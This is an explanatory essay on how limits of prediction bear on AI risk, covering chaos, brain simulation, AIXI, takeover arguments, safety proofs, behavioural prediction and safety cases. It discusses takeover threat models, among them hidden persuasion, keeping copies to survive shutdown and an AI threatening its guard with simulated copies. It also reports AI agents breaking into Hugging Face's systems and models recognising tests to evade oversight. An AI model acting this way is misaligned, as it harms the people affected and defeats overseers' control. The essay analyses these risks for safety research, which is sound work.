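An observer who knows nothing about the Earth would do better to assume that things accelerate downwards, because explaining the fall by attraction between masses would require an enormous unseen object below the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s with a 160 kg ball and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. titotal adds that the post's two pictures, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics, and that the code behind them includes neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

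General relativity is even harder to infer from the frames. Its prediction for an apple's fall over ten centimetres differs from Newton's by less than the width of an atom. The frames are therefore almost equally probable under both theories, and only the theories' simplicity can favour one over the other.

A commenter on titotal's post argued that relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory, because its central equation is short, even though solving it takes a lot of work. But in Solomonoff's scheme, a hypothesis is a program that has to produce the data, so the instructions for solving the equation add to the program's length. And the rule that things fall at a constant acceleration is shorter than either theory.

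Yudkowsky's claim is still defensible as worded, because an ideal reasoner is considering every computable theory before it sees the first frame. But this would be true without the video of the apple, and no real machine could search through all those theories. That leaves the claim that a better reasoner could learn the same physics from much less data than people needed, particularly if it could choose the experiments. A real AI would also start with physics textbooks, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than the one with the webcam.

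### Influence that nobody notices

In another story, an AI confined to one computer says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everybody. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls this ridiculous, but acknowledges finding no written example and relying on what people say. Perhaps few careful people believe it.

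The plan fails on all four questions. The AI would have to know the moods and circumstances of people it has never observed, and compute how each person would react to the previous one. Small errors would grow at every meeting, and the AI would have no way to correct them.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time, which is a very optimistic estimate for a step that relies on tone of voice. The whole plan works about 12% of the time if the AI can't see the results, and about 98% of the time if it can see each result and try each step up to three times. But each failed attempt might alert somebody. If one failure in 20 does, the plan has roughly a one in ten chance of being exposed.

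In the second half of *That Alien Message*, the people of Earth secretly take control of the aliens' world. They think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, study the aliens' psychology first, and see how each step turns out before taking the next. The tone-of-voice plan lacks these advantages. A more modest version of the takeover is quite possible in the real world. An AI could hide its aims while persuading or paying people one at a time and watching what each did. AI systems can already out-argue skilled people in text, although the effect on opinions mostly fades within months.

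### Simulating one particular person

An AI that could simulate you exactly could try out thousands of sentences on the simulation and then say the one that worked. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the brain would prevent this, which would make people harder to manipulate.

AI Impacts reports that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the nerves in sense organs can all behave chaotically under some conditions but not others. The Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7, is typically less than a second. The evidence is weaker for the brain as a whole. Recordings of its electrical activity are unpredictable, but researchers can hardly tell whether this comes from chaos or noise, except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures.

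AI Impacts concludes that even the best physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original after about a second. This confuses the Lyapunov time with the prediction horizon, which also depends on the copy's initial accuracy. If the Lyapunov time is one second and the initial errors are a millionth of what the forecaster can tolerate, the copy stays useful for about 14 seconds. The conclusion still hardly changes, because a useful one-minute forecast would need initial errors about 10²⁶ times smaller than the tolerable error.

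This limit applies to predicting which neurons fire and when. A person's behaviour can be much more predictable, just as July is reliably warmer than January. AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable, and suggests that when they are, the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or the chaos may average out. It also suggests that people predict each other well because their brains are built alike, which lets them imagine themselves in the other's place.

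Chaos may not be the main obstacle. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known how they connect since 1986, but as of 2023 nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm. A wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection, and a person has about 86 billion neurons. Nobody knows how much computation simulating a human brain would take. Estimates range from 10¹¹ operations per second to 10⁴³, depending on whether the model must include only the firing of neurons or also the random motion of molecules. A machine that does 10¹⁸ operations per second could run ten million simulations at once if the lowest estimate is right, but would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to simulate one second if the highest is.

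Some uses of a simulation don't require it to keep matching the original. In a 2010 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, a confined AI threatens to create many copies of its guard and torture them unless the guard lets it out. The guard can't rule out being one of the copies. AI Impacts thinks that chaos weakens this threat, but a copy that diverges from the original within seconds still wouldn't know that it was a copy. A better objection is that the AI would need the guard's memories to make the copies, and it can't get those from a conversation.

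It is already possible to predict individuals approximately. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites a study in which a program using only people's Facebook "likes" assessed their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. Someone who wants to persuade you needs a model about this accurate and a chance to see your replies, each of which gives them new information.

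Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make it harder to build an AI as capable as a person, because copying a brain would be harder or impossible. This seems to matter much less, since a builder who wants human abilities needs a system that thinks roughly as well as people do, not one that has the same next thought as a particular person. Developers built today's language models without copying any brain. If brains use chaos as a source of variety, a computer can use a random number generator instead. AI Impacts raises the possibility that some abilities need quantum effects that chaos amplifies, but gives no example of such an ability.

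### New technology without experiments

The people in Yudkowsky's story work out how the aliens' proteins fold, design machines in a simulation and order the ingredients by post. An unsuspecting helper mixes them, and the machines work the first time.

Part of this has come true since 2008. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most proteins well without any new experiment. But it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades.

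Exact calculation from the laws of physics can't replace such data, because an exact quantum description of n interacting particles with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and mostly find out by experiment where an approximation fails. titotal similarly argues that people found the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time, often with equipment they had built for the purpose.

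How much engineers can design without testing depends on how fast errors grow. As AI Impacts notes, engineers usually choose designs that aren't chaotic, which makes their products easier to predict than nature. Chip designers can simulate billions of transistors before the chip exists because they know from earlier measurements how each part behaves, and because the parts affect each other in limited and known ways. The human body wasn't designed this way, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, even after years of laboratory and animal tests.

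The more defensible claim is that advanced AI could need fewer experiments and choose them better. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing laboratory robots, and says it is a mistake to think of it only as a way to analyse existing data. He thinks that having more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries ten times as frequent. One of his reasons is that biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised that they could use it to edit genes, a delay he attributes only to the lack of a good idea.

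### Running an economy from the centre

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could match a market, because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Prices let them coordinate without sharing all that they know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users buy less, although most never learn why.

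The arithmetic of planning an economy is less of an obstacle for a powerful AI than people once thought. If an economy has ten million products, each with a fixed recipe of other products, working out how much of everything to make takes at most about 10²¹ operations, which a large supercomputer could do in under an hour. The problem gets much harder if the planner must also make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a particular factory, but good approximate answers may be enough.

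Whether AI could overcome limits on observation is a harder question. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation, because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in workers' heads and can process far more of it in one place. Amodei repeats a similar argument from Brynjolfsson, that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now know more about consumers than any decentralised process does. Amodei himself guesses that an economy is more like a chaotic system, which people have to manage mostly in a decentralised way.

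The example of Walmart supports a weaker claim than that central planning would work. Walmart tracks what people buy each day and restocks accordingly, rather than relying on a forecast for the whole year. It also depends on outside prices to judge what things are worth, and it loses customers to rivals when it gets something wrong. A planner for a whole economy would have no outside prices or rivals. It would also have to ask people for information that they had reasons to distort, as Soviet factory managers did when they understated what their factories could produce. Better algorithms help only partly with that, since some of what the planner needs to know doesn't exist until people face a real choice. AI may well make much larger organisations efficient, and perhaps allow companies to coordinate much of what markets do now.

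### What follows from AIXI?

Writers on AI safety sometimes use AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, to illustrate where AI is heading. *That Alien Message* uses AIXI's predictor, Solomonoff induction, to show how much information a perfect reasoner could extract from a flickering star. Yudkowsky is right that something can be limited and still far exceed anything familiar. He gives the example of a supernova, which has limited power but would still overwhelm a fireproof suit.

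But a high limit isn't evidence that any machine we can build will get near it. Even AIXItl, the cut-down version of AIXI, could need thousands of years to choose a single move.

AIXI's weaknesses don't automatically carry over to real AI systems either. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so it can never have a correct model of a world that contains it. It might drop an anvil on its own computer without understanding what that would do. An ordinary robot runs a computable program, so its model of the world can include that program.

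AIXI is more useful for showing that a problem would remain even with perfect reasoning. An agent that cares only about the reward signal it receives has a reason to take control of that signal, and better prediction would only help it do so. This conclusion applies to agents with that goal, but AIXI can't show whether training produces such agents.

### How much room is there above people?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence could do almost everything vastly better than people. They argue that a task may leave little room for improvement because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do it well. AI Impacts gives noughts and crosses as an example of an easy task and predicting a pinball's motion as a hopeless one. Chess left plenty of room for improvement, and computers have been better than the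 best people since 1997.

Critics replied that the same argument would rule out things people have already done. People can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they have reached the moon and live in Antarctica, and they put roofs on their houses instead of forecasting every storm. Chaos doesn't stop people from dominating other animals, so it needn't stop an AI from outcompeting people. Anyone arguing that it would has to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, and continuing progress in science and engineering suggests that they haven't.

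The reply is right that a limit applying equally to both sides doesn't determine who wins a competition. But this doesn't show that an AI would win, because nobody knows how many useful regularities are left or how much intelligence it takes to find them. Heninger and Johnson disagree with their critics less than it seems. They never claimed that intelligence becomes useless, and AI Impacts accepts that engineers can sometimes remove chaos from a system or make it irrelevant.

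### Does skill matter less over long horizons?

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. But they expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer, because the distant future is unpredictable for everyone and simple rules of thumb work about as well there as anything else. They therefore expect AI to be far better than people at engineering but only slightly better, if at all, at being a chief executive.

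If an AI with long-term goals ever fought people for control, those people would have AI tools of their own. In a thought experiment, the paper compares a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and argues that the first probably wouldn't have an overwhelming advantage.

Their evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to young men, on a scale where the average is 5.

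| Later occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 |

Barak and Edelman conclude that quick and accurate thinking matters less in jobs that involve long-term decisions. The figures only weakly support this. AI Impacts points out that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that people with those qualities won't always have the highest test scores. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence mattered little for the biggest decisions. The table also doesn't cover differences as large as one person thinking a hundred times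 faster than another.

Sotala cites figures that point the other way. They come from a long study of Americans who had scored in the top 1% on tests as children. Even within this group, the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter: 3% of them later got a permanent post at one of the 50 leading American universities, compared with 0.4%, and 7.5% had a patent, compared with 3.8%. Research careers last for decades, so skill seems to pay off over long periods in at least some kinds of work. (These people also differed in their interests and opportunities, and the study doesn't separate those from ability.)

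Barak and Edelman also make an argument about training an AI that learns only from whether a plan succeeded at the end. If each of 100 steps has a 10% chance of ruining the plan, a random attempt succeeds about once in 38,000 tries, and in the real world each try could take years. This is a good reason to expect AI to learn short tasks first. But a planner can combine short tasks that it does well, check each result, and change course, so it may not have to learn long plans as a whole.

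Barak and Edelman's point about people with AI tools is stronger, but it holds only if the tools work for the people who use them and those people decide quickly enough. If the company run by AI can make a decision in an hour and the human chief executive takes a week, good advice may come too late to matter. AI Impacts, which is otherwise sympathetic to arguments from chaos, thinks it unlikely that people with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. It says Barak and Edelman have shown the gap to be smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

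### Speed, copies and repeated attempts

Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, but he thinks this hardly matters because experts don't work that way. A good chess player can't calculate the winning line from the first move, but adapts to the position better than a beginner. An AI could have the same kind of advantage if it learned from fewer examples, noticed its mistakes sooner and kept more in mind at once. Sotala cites research suggesting that people can imagine only about three causes and six steps when they simulate a situation in their heads.

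Such advantages require much less of an agent than the abilities in the earlier claims. It needs only to observe what its rivals can observe, compute somewhat more or faster, and correct its errors before they grow. Small advantages can also add up. An agent with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent contests can't predict which ones it will win, but it will win the majority about 89% of the time. Copies similarly protect an AI without requiring it to forecast which ones will survive. If its files are on ten computers and each independently has an even chance of surviving, at least one survives 99.9% of the time.

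These calculations assume that the contests are independent and that the agent can keep playing after it loses. Without the second assumption, having many contests is not an advantage. If its opponents can shut it down after a single defeat, an agent that wins 52% of the time has only about a 1 in 700 chance of surviving ten contests.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would not transform the world in days, he thinks, because five things limit what more intelligence can achieve:

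- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and people respond at their own pace;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos;
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

A simple formula shows how much the outside world's speed can matter. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time and an AI thinks s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

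1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a research project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast would finish it only about 4.6 times as fast, and one that thinks infinitely fast would finish it five times as fast. Running experiments side by side helps if they don't depend on each other's results, and Amodei thinks many important discoveries in biology are independent in this way.

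Amodei also expects the limits to loosen with time. An AI that lacks data can help build a better instrument, and one that has to wait for animal experiments may find a way to replace them with experiments in a dish. Unlike the other limits he lists, constraints from people limit only an AI that respects them. Amodei acknowledges this and says he is describing an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm anyone.

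Sotala goes further and finds it plausible that an AI could take over within days or weeks, mainly because he could find no convincing minimum for how long it would take. This is weak evidence, because a takeover could still be slow even if no one has proved that it must be. He argues that an AI could learn about people from the huge record of their behaviour online, without waiting for them to respond. This would help it predict what people usually do. It would help less with predicting how they would respond to an AI trying to take control, because the record contains no examples of that.

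In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An intruder can try something, see whether it works and try something else, so the break-in didn't require predicting far ahead. The break-in is good evidence that limits on prediction don't prevent AI from doing serious and unwanted things, but much weaker evidence about a takeover, which would have to continue after people had noticed and begun to fight back.

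### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but say that nobody can predict how. They compare this to playing a top chess program. You can be confident that it will beat you without knowing any of its moves, and if you could predict all of them, you would play as well as it does.

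The usual formula for chess ratings makes this precise. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win is 1 and a draw is a half. With a lead of 800 points this is 0.99. Now suppose that an observer can guess each of the stronger player's moves 40% of the time. The chance of guessing all the moves in a 40-move game is about 1 in 10¹⁶. The result is still easy to predict because a great many different games end in the same way, and the stronger player keeps steering towards one of them.

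The chess analogy is a reply to people who won't take the danger seriously until someone describes the exact steps, but it doesn't establish that the danger is real. A chess rating summarises many earlier games played under the same rules, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The result also depends on the starting position and the game. A club player with a king and a rook can beat the world's best chess program if the program has only a king, and a child who knows how to play noughts and crosses well can draw against any program.

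Whether humanity's position is more like an equal game of chess or more like the king and rook depends on what the AI can reach, how soon people notice, whether they can still switch it off, and whether the AI aims to win at all. Kraus (2025) also treats the book's case as unproven in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Chaos doesn't show whether people would lose or be safe, so either claim needs an argument about those facts.

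## Claims that an AI's behaviour can be known in advance

People who decide whether to train, release or switch off an AI system are also bounded agents, and they want to know beforehand how it will behave. Some researchers claim to have proved that nobody can know this about a sufficiently advanced AI. Others want to build AI systems that come with a proof of safety.

### Can a program check every AI for harm?

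In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which a journal published in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible AI, whether it would harm people. They begin with a generous assumption. People have already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. A supervisor would still need a program, Harm(R, D), that determines whether running the program R on the data D would harm anyone. The argument against it has four steps:

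1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program T and input I that do no harm themselves. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks advanced AI is probably impossible to control, but he notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that this proof works "only for arbitrary programs". A supervisor doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out, Turing's result leaves room for a method that gives the right answer for some programs. A checker could answer "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know", and the supervisor could run only the programs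 it calls harmless.

The Linux operating system already lets users load small programs into its core, but only after a checker has verified that they will finish and use only permitted memory. The checker rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite in a form it can check.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. The program in step 2 could be a simple search followed by a command to open a floodgate. Nobody can decide for every possible program whether it will open the gate, but engineers still build reliable floodgate controllers, because they choose which program to install.

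This reply helps only if developers design the AI so that its behaviour can be checked. In 2009 researchers finished a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can say what most of them do. Whether its output harms anyone also depends on the people who read it, so a checker with access only to the model would lack information as well as computation. These obstacles are serious, but they don't come from the halting problem.

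### Predicting an agent more intelligent than oneself

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than people, even if they know its final goals. His proof, like the earlier point about chess programs, is that someone who could predict all of the system's decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the premise that it is more intelligent than people.

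The argument is compatible with many predictions. One can still predict that the stronger chess program will win, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions remain possible.

The proof also seems to have a gap, because people can sometimes predict a decision they couldn't have reached unaided. A weak chess player who has a copy of the program, with the same settings, can predict its moves by running the copy. Yampolskiy could correctly answer that the player and the copy together are as strong as the program, but this means that people with the right tools can sometimes predict a system that outclasses them.

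Safety often doesn't require knowing the exact action. A chess program on a website won't make an illegal move in any position, however skilled it is, because the website rejects illegal moves. People can also check some answers they couldn't have found. They may be unable to factor a 300-digit number, but they can check an AI's proposed factors with one multiplication. Most advice about the world, such as a five-year strategy for a company, can't be checked so quickly.

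### A proof of safety and the world it describes

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's surroundings may respond to what it does;
- a safety specification, which defines in mathematical terms what the AI must not bring about;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

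A warehouse robot, for example, might be required never to be moving when it touches a person. It travels at 2 metres a second, needs half a second to react, and then slows by 2 metres a second every second. In the world model, people move at up to 3 metres a second in any direction. The robot takes 1.5 seconds and 2 metres to stop, and a person covers at most 4.5 metres in that time. A robot that brakes whenever somebody comes within 6.5 metres therefore meets the specification.

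The proof doesn't require a forecast of where anyone will walk, because the model allows for every direction. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such cautious models where they are feasible. But someone cycling at 6 metres a second covers 9 metres while the robot is stopping, so a moving robot could hit them even though the proof is correct. It could also hit someone who steps out from behind a shelf, if the model assumes that the robot sees everybody in time.

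People can write this robot's specification in a sentence, but an AI that gives medical or political advice would need a mathematical definition of harm, and people can't agree on one in ordinary language.

The verifier may need a great deal of computation. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and engineers can partly avoid the problem by verifying a small controller that overrides the network. A robot's braking rule, for example, takes a few lines of code, however large the network that steers the robot.

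The world model is the hardest part, because no proof can establish that it matches the world. Suppose that the verifier proves that the chance of a violation over H steps is at most p. Suppose also that, at each step, the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most ε. The true chance of a violation is then at most

p + Hε

If p is one in a million, H is 10,000 and ε is 0.0001, the second term is 1, so the guarantee is worthless. Even if ε is one in 100 million, the limit is about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the verifier proved.

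Making the model allow for small errors doesn't always help, because in a chaotic system it soon has to allow for almost every outcome, including the bad ones. A long-term guarantee is therefore plausible mainly where feedback keeps the errors small, as the robot's sensors and brakes do.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson, who wrote about formal verification in 2024, think proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. For example, proving that a DNA-making machine will never produce a dangerous virus would require a world model that determines which DNA sequences are dangerous to people, and biologists can't reliably work that out from the sequence.

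Proponents answer that the model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues write that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the AI. People can often make a proof feasible by proving less. For example, the machine's makers could require only that it refuse any sequence resembling a known list of dangerous ones. That is much easier to verify, but it wouldn't stop a new virus.

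Another answer is that AI can help to build the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse mathematically, and cites research in which agents learned models with measurable error. This is promising for situations like those in which the error was measured, but it is weaker evidence about new ones, so the paper also proposes that agents detect and correct departures from the specification. AI could also do much of the verifier's work by finding proofs, since a simple program can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

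The critics seem right about general-purpose AI that talks to millions of people, because nobody has anything close to an adequate model of how those people will respond. The proponents have the better case when a machine has a narrow task and known physical limits.

### What past behaviour reveals

Without a proof of how an AI will behave, people can still watch it and try to extrapolate. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can learn this way.

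One analysis assumes that an AI behaves as if it had a model of causes and effects, and chooses whatever gives the best average result according to that model. An observer watches the AI in one environment and can see how good each result is. The AI is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in that environment. The observer doesn't know the rest of the AI's model. The AI is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

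In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common hidden types of patient and two levels of blood pressure, called A and B.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Well after treatment 0? | Well after treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no | yes |
| 2 | B | no | yes |
| 3 | B | yes | no |
| 4 | A | yes | yes |
| 5 | B | no | no |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose that all the patients also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure at level A. Nobody has observed what happens to patients of types 2, 3 and 5 at that level. In one model that fits all the data, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another that also fits, the figures would be 40% and 80%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't tell which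 treatment it will choose.

The observer can still calculate limits on how well each treatment works. All of the 40% of patients who were already at level A get well with treatment 1, and half of them get well with treatment 0. Treatment 1 therefore works for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 works for between 20% and 80%. As far as the AI can tell, treatment 1 could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better.

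In the simplest case, the general rule is as follows. Let P(z) be how often the new condition z already occurred in the data, and assume that the decisions don't affect it. Let G(d) be the share of all cases in which z held and decision d gave a good result. The observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

G(d) > G(d*) + 1 − P(z)

The last term, 1 − P(z), is the share of cases in which nobody saw the new condition. In the example, the inequality fails because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. If 90% of patients had been at level A, with the same success rates, it would hold because 0.9 is greater than 0.45 + 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0. At those success rates, the observer can rule out treatment 0 whenever more than two thirds of patients were at level A.

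Bellot and colleagues prove that this bound is tight, so any decision the rule fails to exclude is the better one under some model that fits the data. More data of the same kind wouldn't help exclude it. The range is often wide because the most interesting new situations have seldom or never occurred before.

Weaker assumptions widen it further. The table gives the lowest value that each treatment's advantage over the other could have in the AI's model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's value were above zero.

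| Situation | Advantage of treatment 1 | Advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug, and the AI's beliefs about the original environment are exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Second drug, and those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Second drug, and the AI has its own measure of health, which counts a recovered patient as healthy at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
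| Older patients instead of the second drug: 90% are at level A, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| A change of an unknown kind in blood pressure | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The last row is true for any data. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, they can't rule out any decision by watching the AI beforehand. The same is true if nobody knows how the AI's goal relates to the results the observer sees. The figures for older patients may be too pessimistic, because the bound for that case isn't tight.

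The range narrows if the AI is grounded in several environments, and narrows further if the observer knows which causes are connected. For example, if blood pressure were unrelated to everything else that affects recovery, the patients already at level A would be representative of all patients. Treatment 1 works for all of the patients at level A and treatment 0 works for half of them, so an AI that knew this would choose treatment 1.

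Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour reveals what an AI believes about fairness and harm. An AI's behaviour can't show whether it believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. But behaviour does limit what the AI can believe about harm. In the medical example, the AI's estimate of the share of patients who get well with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1 must be between 0% and 40%.

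These bounds cover every model that fits the data, including very contrived ones. An observer who has good reason to think that simple models are more likely could often make a useful forecast where the theorem rules out nothing, though it wouldn't be a guarantee. The observer in the theorem also can't look inside the AI or try out the new condition. (In the earlier theorem by Richens and Abel, an experimenter could recover an agent's world model by setting it goals, but only for the environment that the agent was already able to handle.)

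Testing is meant to try out the new condition, but it works less well if the AI can tell a test from real use. Real use is then a condition that never occurred in the test data, so P(z) is zero and the rule can't exclude any decision. Many AI systems will behave the same way in both, but a perfect test record can't establish that a particular system will.

### Safety cases and tests

Developers today rely on evidence of safety because they don't have proofs. Testing alone gives rather weak evidence about rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After passing 10,000 such tests, a system that people use 100 million times a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day, even if the tests resemble real use.

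A safety case combines tests with other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI, whose developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

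Someone arguing for a training run might claim that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that its sandbox (an isolated computer environment) would stop most attempts, and that monitors would notice most of the rest. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000 when the failures are independent, but one time in ten when the same weakness causes all of them. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the safeguards share a weakness, which is hard to establish in advance.

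After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI proposed to require structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

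The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes proposed guidelines for how developers train, contain and monitor models. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment.

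*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process for a training run's safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers then read the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run. Because people keep correcting the safety case under these rules, it is closer to feedback control than to a forecast.

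OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company trains frontier models without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment (their tendency to do what their developers intend) to prevent harm. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) proposes shared standards under which developers would demonstrate their safeguards before reaching each new capability threshold.

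All of this is OpenAI's account of its own work. In November it also signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training. Goodfire's researchers study what happens inside a model, so the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved for behaviour don't apply directly to their work.

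Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model just before its release is not enough, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, inside the company, and because models may recognise tests. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subverting safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

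The fourth claim affects how much the second and third are worth. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would try to subvert its safeguards. If the tests would detect such a model 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 17%.

How much the assessors can find also depends on what OpenAI lets them see. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security, and chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but also says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

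Full access wouldn't remove the assessors' own limits. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess and may explain how any redactions by OpenAI affect its conclusions.
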